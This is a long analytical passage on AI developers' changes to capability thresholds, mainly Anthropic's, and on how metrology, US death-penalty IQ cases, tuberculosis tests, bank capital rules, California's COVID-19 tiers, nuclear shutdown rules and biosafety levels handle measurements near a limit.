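Critics suspect that developers move a threshold when a model reaches it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. He still wants developers to honour thresholds that seem mistaken, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons why a crossing should not count.

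Defenders of these changes reply that early thresholds were guesses and that it would be foolish not to correct them. Anthropic's experience with automated research supports this. The company judged that models that could do 40-hour tasks still could not replace its researchers, so treating those test results as proof of automated research would have triggered the threshold too early. Mowshowitz partly agrees, noting that if developers could never loosen a rule, they could never risk making a strict one. But he thinks the standard for changing a rule should be much higher than it is, especially when a decision about a particular model is pending.

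The reply doesn't cover every change. Anthropic moved security against states into its industry recommendations because of competition, not because it had learned that such security was unnecessary, and it still recommends it. The change was in what the company was willing to do alone, so it can't be justified by better evidence about the danger.

Williams and Freund defend the change on different grounds. They think it is better to be open about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company would not follow. Demanding requirements had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold. The November announcement is consistent with this, since Anthropic declared a crossing once doing so had fewer consequences. A critic could fairly answer that the declaration was easier because Anthropic had already removed the most demanding requirement.

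Four things would help to distinguish a corrected guess from a moved line:

- **Timing.** A change is more suspicious if the developer makes it after seeing a model's results and before deciding on its release. But developers also learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, so bad timing isn't proof. A developer could remove much of the suspicion by judging the current model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both answers.
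- **Direction.** Honest mistakes should sometimes lead to stricter rules. If each correction were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would all loosen the rules only about 3% of the time. Developers that deliberately start with cautious thresholds will loosen them more often than that, however.
- **Published reasons.** A good reason cites evidence about the danger that others can check. Competition may be a good reason to change a promise, but it doesn't show that the original threshold was wrong.
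- **Outside review.** A reviewer should examine the new wording before it takes effect, not just the developer's judgment of a model.

The table applies the first three to the main changes in Anthropic's policy. "Looser" means the threshold became harder to reach or Anthropic had fewer duties.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying threshold becomes a checkpoint, October 2024 | Seven months before the first ASL-3 release | Looser | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not need ASL-3 |
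| Promise to define the next level ends, March 2025 | Two months before that release | Looser | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders, May 2025 | The same month as that release | Looser | Insider theft adds little to the main threats |
| AI R&D-4 goes and stronger security becomes a recommendation, February 2026 | Two weeks after Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4 | Looser | Competition, and the difficulty of specifying future controls |
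| New definition of a doubling, April 2026 | The same month as Mythos Preview | Mixed: productivity alone doesn't count, but an expected doubling does | Readers found the wording unclear |
| New threshold for novel weapons, May 2026 | Two weeks before Mythos 5 | Mixed: the model must replace scarce experts, but the harm no longer has to far exceed COVID-19 | A closer match to the threat |
| Second comparison for a doubling, July 2026 | A month before Anthropic reported signs of acceleration | Looser | Only runaway acceleration should count |

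Anthropic also made changes that are not on this list. It added new thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to order outside reviews of Risk Reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not used this power for the August report. METR's review came closest to an independent check, but it examined the judgment on Opus 4.6 rather than the wording of the threshold. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, although it did not remove anything.

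The 2024 change looks most like correcting an earlier guess, because Anthropic made it early and based it on its view of the danger. The narrowing of ASL-3 security looks more like relaxing a standard to make it easier to meet, since Anthropic made that change days before the standard applied and cited no new evidence.

The July 2026 change is the hardest to judge. Anthropic's reason fits the purpose of the threshold, but the company made the threshold harder to reach while its own measures were beginning to suggest acceleration, and the public could not see most of those measures. Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold, which would have been strange if it had rewritten the threshold to avoid ever crossing it.

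## How do other fields decide when a measurement lies close to a limit?

Laboratories, courts and doctors also have to act on measurements close to a cutoff, and some of them follow written rules. A laboratory can set its own cutoff away from the legal limit. An American court may have to hear other evidence when an IQ score is near the cutoff, and a doctor can repeat a borderline blood test. These rules all deal with measurement error, but they differ in who bears the consequences of mistakes.

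### Guard bands in metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the most exact rules. The main international guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), often called JCGM 106, from the JCGM, a joint committee of scientific and standards organisations. Laboratories also use *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit them. Both concern decision rules, which specify how to allow for measurement error when declaring that something meets a requirement.

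The rules use two limits. The tolerance limit is the requirement itself, such as the most lead the law allows in drinking water. The acceptance limit is the reading at which the laboratory changes its verdict. The gap between them is the guard band, and its size usually depends on the standard uncertainty, *u*, which is analogous to the standard error of a test score.

Under simple acceptance, the two limits are the same and the guard band is zero. Under guarded acceptance, the laboratory accepts an item only if its reading is safely inside the tolerance limit. Under guarded rejection, it rejects an item only if the reading is safely outside. For guarded acceptance with an upper limit,

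acceptance limit = tolerance limit − guard band.

Suppose the law allows 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the standard uncertainty is 0.5. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, the acceptance limit is 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9. The riskiest sample that the laboratory can accept is one that reads exactly 9. If the errors follow a bell curve and the laboratory knows nothing else about the water, the chance that this sample is really over the legal limit is

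1 − Φ((10 − 9) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 2.3%,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. The table applies all three rules to four readings.

| Reading | Chance that the true value is over 10 | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance (limit 9) | Guarded rejection (limit 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 0.8% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 9.5 | 16% | Accept | Reject | Accept |
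| 10.4 | 79% | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 11.2 | 99.2% | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Simple acceptance is also known as "shared risk". The testing company TÜV Rheinland explains that when a reading is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50%, whether the verdict is pass or fail. This risk may be acceptable if the instrument is so precise that few readings fall near the limit. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from Britain's accreditation body, includes a version of the rule that allows simple acceptance only if the uncertainty is below a set maximum.

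Guarded acceptance protects the people who drink the water, but it also causes some of the supplier's legal water to be rejected. Water that truly contains 9.5 micrograms is within the legal limit but would fail about 84% of the time. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), which contains the same text as JCGM 106, calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A wider guard band reduces the first and increases the second. Better measurement can reduce both. If the laboratory averages four readings with independent errors, the uncertainty halves and the acceptance limit can rise to 9.5 with no extra risk to consumers.

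Guarded rejection suits cases where a false accusation is worse than a missed violation. If a speed camera has a standard uncertainty of 2 km/h and the limit is 100 km/h, police who use the same guard band would fine only drivers recorded above 104 km/h. Some speeding drivers would escape a fine, but few drivers would be fined wrongly.

A laboratory can also report that a result is uncertain. ILAC's guidelines allow for four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The testing company Kiwa accepts results that are inside the limit but too close to be certain, and marks them "Accepted*" so the customer can see which passes were narrow. Kiwa makes an exception when a standard's limit already includes a guard band, since adding another would count the same uncertainty twice.

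ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, recognises that no single decision rule suits every measurement, according to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*. But when a customer asks whether an item meets a specification, the standard requires the laboratory to define the decision rule clearly, as the American standards body ANSI notes. The laboratory and the customer should agree on the rule before anyone takes the measurement. Once both sides know that a sample reads 9.5, choosing the rule means choosing the verdict, and the supplier will find good arguments for simple acceptance while the consumer finds equally good ones for a guard band.

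### Hall v. Florida: a score as a range

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but it left the states to decide how to identify them. Doctors look for significantly low intellectual functioning, difficulty coping with everyday life (adaptive deficits), and onset in childhood. The usual cutoff for low intellectual functioning is an IQ of about 70, two standard deviations below the average of 100.

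Florida turned that line into a strict cutoff, so a prisoner who had not scored 70 or below could not present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, but the sentencing court had excluded the two lowest scores, and the rest ranged from 71 to 80. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, but under Florida's rule he could not use that as evidence.

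In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down Florida's rule, which treated an imprecise IQ score as exact and used it to exclude evidence that experts would have considered. Every IQ test has a standard error of measurement, and the Court noted that a score of 71 generally reflects a range of 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. The Court held that when a score is within the test's margin of error, the defendant must be able to present other evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits.

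This works like a guard band of about five points above 70, except that a score inside it doesn't decide the case. The Court found only that Hall "may or may not be" disabled. Because his score fell in the band, he had the right to a fuller inquiry, in which he still had to prove his claim.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that the band conflicted with the burden of proof. States may require a defendant to show that he is more likely than not disabled. But if someone scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2, Alito calculated, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is only about 17%. With a score of 74, the chance is about 2.5%. He also pointed out that a fixed margin of five points was more than twice the standard error of Hall's latest test, which was 2.16.

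Alito's arithmetic is a weaker objection to a rule that only lets the court hear more evidence, because a small chance of a wrongful execution can justify a hearing. It would be a strong objection if a score of 74 were enough to exempt a defendant from execution. Alito also objected that the majority was allowing evidence about a defendant's everyday functioning to make up for an IQ score that was too high. States had generally required defendants to prove low intelligence and adaptive deficits separately, and the issue arose again in the next case.

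Florida had also argued that it already allowed for error because prisoners could take as many tests as they liked. The majority replied briefly that a flawed test can give the same wrong score repeatedly and that analysing several scores together is "a complicated endeavor", but it did not explain how to do that analysis.

### Hamm v. Smith: five scores from one person

Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama for a murder in 1997, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. Alabama requires a defendant to prove an IQ of 70 or below. A federal trial court called it a "close case", turned to evidence about Smith's schooling and daily life, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed. The US Supreme Court took the case, *Hamm v. Smith*, to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, but dismissed it on 21 May 2026 without deciding. The New Republic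 explains that the Court doesn't usually announce the vote in a dismissal, but that the other five justices must have been in favour because four dissented.

The dismissal left the appeals court's ruling in place, so Alabama can't execute Smith, but it set no national rule. The table shows what the main proposals would mean for his scores.

| Rule | Result for Smith | What follows |
|---|---|---|
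| Lower end of the lowest score's error range | 72 − 3 = 69 | The court hears other evidence |
| Median | 74 | The claim fails |
| Average | 74.6 | The claim fails |
| Overlap of the three error ranges in the opinions | 72 to 75 | The claim fails |
| Highest score | 78 | The claim fails |
| Composite score | Probably 72 to 74 | Depends on the composite's own error range |
| All the scores together with other evidence | No single number | The trial court found Smith disabled |

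Alito, dissenting again, criticized the first rule by imagining a student with a dozen scores, five of them 100, most of the others in the 90s, and one of 71. A court would have to ignore eleven scores and act on the outlier. He was right about the statistics. Suppose someone's true IQ is 78 and each test has a standard error of 3. One test has about a 7% chance of giving a score of 73 or lower, which is low enough for its error range to reach 70. Over five tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one such score is about 29%. By then the appeals court had itself rejected the rule, saying that it had considered all the scores together.

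Looking only at the highest score has the opposite fault. Alito did not insist on this approach, but he argued that higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, poor sleep or lack of effort can lower a score but nothing raises it above the person's ability. By the same reasoning, an AI model's test score is a lower bound on its capability. This reasoning is weaker for IQ tests, because the majority in *Hall* listed practice from earlier tests and lucky guesses, which both raise scores, among the causes of error.

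Alito's most rigorous option was the composite, which treats several tests as one longer test. For *k* tests that all correlate with one another to the same degree, *r*,

composite = 100 + (sum of each score's distance from 100) / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*).

Smith's distances from 100 add up to −127. His composite is 73.5 if the correlation is 0.9 and 72.3 if it is 0.8. Both are below his average of 74.6, because doing badly on five different tests is rarer than doing badly on one. This supports a professional association's argument to the Court that when all of someone's scores are near the boundary, the true score may be lower still. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, but the composite formula explains it better, because regression normally pulls an estimate back towards 100.

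Under Alito's approach, a court could reject the claim unless the composite's error range reached 70. If each test had a reliability of 0.97 (a standard error of about 2.6 points), the lower end of the 95% range would be 71.1 if the tests had a correlation of 0.9 and 69.8 if they had a correlation of 0.8. These values are illustrative, and an expert would need the real ones for Smith's tests. Even the most mathematical rule could therefore depend on a statistic that no expert in the case had calculated.

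Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, defended considering all the evidence together. No expert at the trial had used a formula to combine Smith's scores, and she found no state legislature or court that required one. She and Alito relied on the same psychology handbook, which describes composites and medians but also advises clinicians to interpret the full set of scores "using clinical judgment". Alito replied that without a formula the outcome would depend on which expert the judge believed, and the lower courts had admitted that this was largely true in Smith's case.

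A court that relies on judgment can consider evidence that a formula ignores, but prisoners can't know in advance where the line is. Formulas are predictable, but there are several respectable ones, and a court that chooses among them after seeing the scores has about as much discretion as one that uses no formula.

Meanwhile, similar prisoners get different results. Smith, who never scored below 72, is safe from execution, while Ronnie Fuston, who scored 59, 69, 75 and 81, is not. Oklahoma bars any claim from a person who has ever scored 76 or above on a recognised test, so Fuston's 81 meant he did not even get a hearing. In August 2026, a federal appeals court let this stand (Tymkovich (2026), in *Fuston v. Quick*), but it did not endorse the rule. It could intervene only if the state court had unreasonably applied law that the Supreme Court had clearly established, and the Supreme Court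 had established none on how to treat multiple scores.

Oklahoma's cutoff includes a margin of five points, but a score above that margin on any single test is enough to rule out intellectual disability, which undoes some of the protection. If someone's true IQ is exactly 70 and each test has a standard error of 3, the chance of scoring 76 or more is about 3% on one test and about 16% on at least one of five. More testing should make the decision more accurate, but under this rule it makes the state more likely to execute a disabled person.

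The Supreme Court has not yet returned to the question. A month after the dismissal, it declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case*, reports that he will probably be executed, even though experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible.

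### Borderline tuberculosis tests

Medicine can often repeat a test within days, which a court can't easily do. One example is T-SPOT.TB, a blood test for tuberculosis infection in people who may have no symptoms. The laboratory exposes immune cells to proteins from the bacterium, and each cell that responds by releasing interferon-gamma leaves a spot. More spots than in an unexposed control sample suggest infection.

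Under the US instructions for the test, a count of four spots or fewer is negative, five to seven is borderline, and eight or more is positive. A patient with a borderline result should give a new blood sample for a second test. If that is borderline too, the doctor decides from other tests and the patient's history, such as contact with someone who has the disease. In many other countries, six spots count as positive, so a count of six or seven is borderline in the US but positive there.

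A borderline result is different from a failed test. If the control samples don't behave as they should, the measurement is invalid regardless of the spot count. In the rival QuantiFERON test, "indeterminate" refers only to this kind of failure. That test has traditionally used a single cutoff, 0.35 international units of interferon-gamma per millilitre, with no borderline zone.

When a result is near that cutoff, a repeat test often falls on the other side. In 2013, John Metcalfe and colleagues reported that when laboratories repeated an earlier version of the QuantiFERON test, results near the cutoff typically varied by up to 0.24 units in either direction. A patient with a result of exactly 0.35 could therefore get anything from 0.11 to 0.59 the next time. The researchers advised caution with positive results below 0.59, which amounts to a guard band above the cutoff.

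In 2014, Susan Dorman and colleagues reported larger reversals among American healthcare workers tested every six months. Between 6% and 8% of those who began with a negative blood test later had a positive one, compared with about 1% on the older skin test. About three quarters of the workers newly positive on the blood test were negative when retested. Some reversals were to be expected because the group included only people whose results had just changed, and a few may have reflected real changes in the body over six months. But most of the new positives were probably false alarms, and anyone treated because of one would have taken months of unnecessary drugs.

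A second test doesn't always settle a borderline case. Suppose a patient's count would average six spots over many samples and varies only by chance (following a Poisson distribution). A repeat test would be negative 29% of the time, borderline 46% and positive 26%. The doctor would get a clear answer in slightly more than half of such cases, but whether it was positive or negative would be mostly luck. Retesting works well for patients whose first result was unusual for them, but badly for those whose average count is borderline.

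US guidelines also suggest that doctors retest people who test positive but are unlikely to be infected, even if the first result was well above the cutoff. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people are infected, and the test detects 90% of infections but wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. It will flag 90 infected people and 297 healthy ones, so most positives are wrong. If the doctor requires two positive results and the errors are independent, about 81 infected and 9 healthy people remain. Retesting removes nearly all the false alarms but misses nine more infections. Repeating only positive results therefore makes false alarms less likely and missed infections more likely, whereas repeating borderline results doesn't favour either error in advance.

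### Who bears the error, and what each rule needs

| Rule | What happens close to the limit | Who bears most of the risk | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | The reading decides | Both sides | An error small enough to ignore |
| Guarded acceptance | The item fails | The producer | A known error |
| Guarded rejection | The item passes | The consumer or the public | A known error |
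| *Hall v. Florida* | The court hears other evidence | The state can't end the case on the score, but the defendant must still prove disability | A known error and other relevant evidence |
| Oklahoma's cutoff | One score of 76 or more ends the claim | The defendant | Tests that rarely score too high |
| T-SPOT.TB borderline zone | The patient takes the test again | The patient waits, and the final result can be wrong either way | A repeat with fresh errors |

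The guard band is the easiest of these rules to apply, but it depends most on knowing the measurement error. Laboratories can estimate their error by measuring samples with known contents, and IQ test publishers estimate theirs by testing large groups. No test can definitively identify tuberculosis infection in people without symptoms, so researchers can measure how often test results agree, but not directly how often they are right. AI developers have a similar problem estimating the error from weak elicitation.

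Repeating a measurement helps only if the errors change from one attempt to the next. A fresh blood sample meets this condition fairly well. IQ tests only partly meet it, because people remember earlier tests and the same examiner may make the same mistake. A badly calibrated instrument will repeat its error in a second reading. When repetition can't help, the remaining option is to look for a different kind of evidence, as in *Hall*. That takes longer and depends more on judgment, but none of the other rules can correct a test that is consistently wrong.

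## How do other fields handle conflicting indicators and situations no rule foresaw?

Guard bands and retesting help when a single measurement is close to a limit. They don't settle what to do when two sound measurements point to different tiers, or when something happens that no specific rule covers. Other fields' rules for these cases fall into five types.

| Type of rule | Main example | Problem it addresses |
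|---|---|---|
| The worst indicator decides | US blood pressure categories | Two measurements fall in different categories |
| A supervisor can override the indicators | US bank capital rules | The numbers look good but the bank is badly run |
| Relaxing requires a delay | California's COVID-19 tiers | Results swing from week to week |
| Default to a safe state | Shutdown rule for US nuclear reactors | No listed action fits the situation |
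| Intermediate tier | "BSL-2 plus" laboratories | One level seems too weak and the next too demanding |

### The worst indicator decides

A blood pressure reading gives the systolic pressure, which is the peak as the heart contracts, and the diastolic pressure, which is the low point between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. Under the 2025 US guideline, stage 1 hypertension starts at 130 systolic or 80 diastolic, and stage 2 at 140 or 90. Merck Manuals' *Classification of Blood Pressure in Adults* notes that a patient whose two numbers fall in different categories belongs in the higher one. Someone with a reading of 118/84 therefore has stage 1 hypertension, even though 118 is a normal systolic pressure.

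This makes medical sense because a normal number doesn't cancel the risk from a high one. Many older people, for example, have stiff arteries that raise only the systolic pressure.

The drawback is that an error in either number can cause a false alarm. Suppose a patient's true pressure is 125/76, below both stage 1 cutoffs, and single readings vary with a standard deviation of 8 for systolic and 5 for diastolic. One reading has a 27% chance of reaching 130 systolic and a 21% chance of reaching 80 diastolic. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 42%. Averaging four readings halves both standard deviations and reduces the chance to 15%. In practice the two errors tend to move together, so both false alarm rates would be somewhat lower. US guidelines accordingly use the average of two or more readings taken on two or more occasions.

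A false alarm also matters less if the higher category doesn't automatically bring strong treatment. AMA's *New BP guideline* explains that the 2025 guideline kept the four categories from 2017. The 2017 guideline had lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of American adults classified as having the condition from about 32% to 46%. The share recommended for drugs rose by only about two percentage points, because the guideline advised most of the newly classified patients to change their diet and exercise first.

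US bank supervisors apply the same principle to capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under a system called prompt corrective action, supervisors must impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. The table gives the Federal Reserve's main cutoffs, as percentages, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
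|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized: every ratio at least | 10 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Adequately capitalized: every ratio at least | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Undercapitalized: any ratio below | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalized: any ratio below | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A bank with capital ratios of 12, 10, 9 and 3.9 percent is undercapitalized because of the last one, the leverage ratio, even though the first three are far above the requirements for the top category. Those three compare capital with risk-weighted assets, so a bank can improve them by buying assets that the rules treat as safe. The leverage ratio ignores risk weights, so it shows when a bank has too many of these assets for its capital. Letting one bad ratio decide is sensible here because the ratios detect different problems. It would make less sense for the four tests OpenAI used for High capability in biology, which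 mostly measure one broad skill.

California also used the worse indicator when it set COVID-19 restrictions. On 30 August 2020, the state put every county into one of four coloured tiers, from purple (the most restrictive) through red and orange to yellow. The tier depended on new cases per 100,000 people and the percentage of positive tests. If the two measures pointed to different tiers, the county went into the stricter one, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra.

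### When supervisors can override the numbers

The Federal Reserve Board can treat a bank more strictly than its capital ratios alone would require. It can reclassify a well-capitalized bank as adequately capitalized, or subject a weaker bank to measures meant for the next category down. The Board can do this if the bank is in an unsafe condition or has failed to correct a less-than-satisfactory rating, received in its latest examination, for asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. It must first give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

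The power has limits that make it more predictable. The Board can use it only to treat a bank more strictly, and only by one category. It also can't move a significantly undercapitalized bank into the critically undercapitalized category, which has its own test (tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much wider discretion and can use it to treat a model more or less strictly.

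Supervisors need such a power because capital ratios tend to fall only after a bank is already in trouble. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of low capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

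But an override is useful only if supervisors use it in time. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital ratios well above the minimums for the top category before it collapsed in March 2023. Its bonds had lost much of their value, and its ratios left out most of that loss. Supervisors had the authority to look beyond the ratios, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and did too little to make it fix the ones they had identified.

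Officials in California could set stricter or looser restrictions than the indicators called for. The California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy*, in its final version from 2021, allowed state and county officials to agree on extra restrictions at any time, including a move across several tiers. When a county's figures had worsened for two weeks, the state reviewed the latest ten days of data, including hospital admissions, and the county could stay in its tier if there were objective signs of stability or improvement. The review avoided closing businesses because of an outbreak that was already ending, but it gave officials under pressure from local businesses a way to postpone a closure.

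### Hysteresis: slower to relax than to tighten

If California had used only the latest figures, a county near a cutoff could have changed tier every week. Restaurants would have opened and closed repeatedly, and officials could not have learned what effect each reopening had.

Engineers avoid this kind of switching with hysteresis, which makes a system's state depend on its history as well as its current measurement. A heater may turn on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so at 20°C it can be either on or off. In a safety rule, hysteresis usually means moving down to weaker restrictions takes more evidence than moving up to stronger ones. Two counties with identical figures could be in different tiers because one had not yet waited long enough to move down.

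A California county could move to a less strict tier only after spending at least three weeks in its current tier and meeting the next tier's criteria for two consecutive weeks. It could move only one tier at a time, even if its figures were good enough for two. CalChamber Alert's *State Releases Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020) reports that a county had to meet the criteria for both measures to move to a less strict tier, but a worse result on either could move it to a stricter one. From October 2020, larger counties also had to meet a health equity measure, which tracked conditions in their disadvantaged areas. A poor result on this measure could keep a county in its tier but could not move it to a stricter one (State of California, 2020).

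Requiring consecutive good results filters out luck surprisingly well. If a county has probability *p* of meeting the criteria in any week, and the weeks are independent, the average wait for two good weeks in a row is

(1 + *p*) / *p*² weeks,

compared with 1/*p* weeks if one good week is enough.

| County | Chance of a good week | Average wait, one good week | Average wait, two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
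| Clearly ready to relax | 90% | 1.1 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Exactly at the cutoff | 50% | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Not ready to relax | 20% | 5 weeks | 30 weeks |

Requiring a second week delays relaxation by about nine days in a county that is ready for it, and by an average of 25 weeks in a county that would be relaxing by mistake. The benefit is smaller if errors persist, for example when the same laboratory reports its cases late two weeks in a row.

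California also required two bad weeks before tightening restrictions. This delay worked less well than the one before relaxing them, which protected people when the figures were noisy, because it suited only a slow-moving epidemic. The case figures were already a week old when the state assessed them, so about three weeks could pass between an increase and the response. If cases double every ten days, they grow more than fourfold in that time. On 16 November 2020, as cases rose across the state, Governor Gavin Newsom suspended the delay before tightening. According to CASBO, an association of school business officials, the state could now act on a single week of data, change tiers on any day and move a county more than one tier at once. Counties had to apply the new restrictions the next day.

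Small counties needed a separate rule because their case rates were so erratic. Alpine County has about 1,200 people. One new case a week there equals

(1 / 7) / 1,200 × 100,000 ≈ 12 cases per 100,000 people per day,

well above the original purple cutoff of 7. The same rate in Los Angeles County would mean almost 1,200 new cases every day. The state therefore began using absolute numbers of cases alongside rates for counties with fewer than 106,000 people. At first this could only save a small county from moving to a stricter tier. In April 2021, after lobbying by rural counties, the state allowed it to help them relax too, as CSAC, the association of California's counties, reported. The counties still had to wait the full three weeks.

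The state also raised its cutoffs while the system was running, but it announced the conditions for doing so in advance. In March 2021 it declared that the cutoff for purple would rise from 7 to 10 cases per 100,000 people once the most disadvantaged areas had received 2 million vaccine doses. At 4 million doses, the limit for yellow would rise from just under 1 case to just under 2. Earlier weeks would count, so a county with 8 cases and low test positivity for two weeks before the first change would qualify for red as soon as the new cutoff applied. Critics could still dispute the new numbers, but they could not easily accuse the state of waiting to see which counties would benefit. An AI developer that changes a threshold as its model approaches it would find a similar accusation much harder to answer.

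### Shutting down when no rule fits

All these rules assume that somebody has written the tiers. Nuclear reactor operators must also plan for failures that their rulebook doesn't list. Each American reactor's licence includes technical specifications. These contain limiting conditions for operation (LCOs), such as how many emergency cooling pumps must work, and the actions to take if the plant doesn't meet one. The specifications can list what to do if one pump fails, but not for every combination of failures.

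LCO 3.0.3 applies when the plant fails to meet a condition and the specifications list no action, when the operators can't complete the listed action in time, or when the listed action is to follow LCO 3.0.3. Operators must then shut the reactor down on a fixed timetable. The table shows the timetable in *Westinghouse STS*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors.

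| Hours after the rule applies | What operators must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Started to act |
| 7 | Reached hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the coolant still very hot |
| 13 | Reached hot shutdown, with the coolant below about 177°C |
| 37 | Reached cold shutdown, with the coolant at or below about 93°C |

Operators can stop the shutdown if they repair the fault or reach a situation for which the specifications list an action. Under LCO 3.0.3, the lack of an applicable instruction is enough to start the shutdown, and operators don't need to establish first that the unexpected condition is dangerous. OpenAI's default halt on development differs mainly in that it applies only once the company has found that a model is Critical.

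The rule seems to have applied rarely enough to be tolerable. *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), an industry proposal to relax the rule, counted 52 immediate shutdowns required by technical specifications in ten years and about 1,000 reactor-years of operation, or roughly one every 19 years per reactor. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3. In many of the other cases they presumably fixed the fault in time, so the rule also worked as a deadline for repairs.

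The industry complained that shutting down has its own risks. Most of the equipment covered by the specifications is on standby, so a fault in it doesn't disturb a reactor running steadily at full power. But a rapid shutdown puts many systems to work at once, and people make more mistakes when they are short of time. According to the NRC's own enforcement guidance, a plant is safest at full operation or in cold shutdown, and moving between the two can increase the risk. Defaulting to a safe state can therefore cause harm during the transition.

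In January 2026, the NRC approved a more flexible version. The PWR Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025) explains that operators get six hours to assess the risk and take measures to manage it. If they find continued operation acceptable and the problem was unplanned, they have until 24 hours after it began to start shutting down. If they don't finish the assessment, they must start after six hours. Doubt still leads to a shutdown, but operators have time to resolve it first. Plants must apply individually to use the new version, and Limerick in Pennsylvania had done so by March, according to the NRC's *Monthly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* (2026).

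The NRC's staff had asked for safeguards against abuse of the extra time. Honcharik (2024) reports in *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* that the industry planned to accept an added chance of core damage of up to 1 in 100,000 per event, if operators also took steps to manage the risk. Spread over 24 hours, that limit would allow a condition that would create a 1 in 270 chance of core damage if it lasted all year. The staff therefore asked the industry to consider a second limit, on the risk at any given moment. They also wanted operators to document their reasoning well enough for a knowledgeable outsider to follow it.

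However, requiring a calculation created a new gap. If all of a reactor's leak monitors fail, the added risk is obviously low, but it can't be calculated because the plant's risk model doesn't include the monitors. A strict rule would have denied operators the extra time in one of the safest cases. The industry promised to look for criteria for conditions whose risk nobody could quantify.

The NRC has also reduced the need for the default by filling gaps in the rules as experience reveals them. NRC's *Model Safety Evaluation for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler* covers an earlier change that added specific actions for situations that would otherwise have triggered LCO 3.0.3. The default gives the regulator time to write a better rule because the plant still has a rule to follow in the meantime.

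### An unofficial tier between two official ones

People applying a system of tiers sometimes invent a tier between two existing ones. American laboratories that handle microbes follow four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. BSL-2 is for microbes of moderate hazard, and BSL-3 is for those that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled. A BSL-3 laboratory needs special ventilation and controlled entry, which are expensive to add to an existing building. Many institutions use "BSL-2 plus" for work that seems too risky for BSL-2 but not risky enough for BSL-3.

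The US government's biosafety manual defines only four levels, but it has long recommended combining levels for some work, such as growing small research quantities of HIV in a BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices. Institutions have turned this kind of case-by-case advice into their own intermediate tier. Boston University's *Enhanced Biosafety Level 2 (BSL-2+) Guidance* requires at least double gloves, a disposable gown or suit, respiratory protection, a sink and eyewash inside the containment space, and airflow into the laboratory. The university's biosafety committee decides which projects need this level and can add further requirements. At Dartmouth College, BSL-2+ is the highest level researchers may use (*Dartmouth's Biosafety Level Determination Guidelines (2022)*).

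The intermediate tier lets a committee add precautions against a particular danger without requiring a new building. For example, if a microbe spreads through the air but rarely causes severe disease, the committee can require respirators. The tier also reduces the damage from a wrong decision, as Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels do.

Nobody outside an institution can tell exactly what its "BSL-2 plus" label means. Two laboratories could both use the label when only one has protective airflow. Environmental Health & Engineering's *BSL-2+* (2025), an introduction to a safety consultancy's guide, reports that, even after many years of use, institutions still struggle to decide when to use the tier and which BSL-3 practices to adopt. The tier can also become a substitute for BSL-3, since a committee that would have required the full level may settle for part of it.

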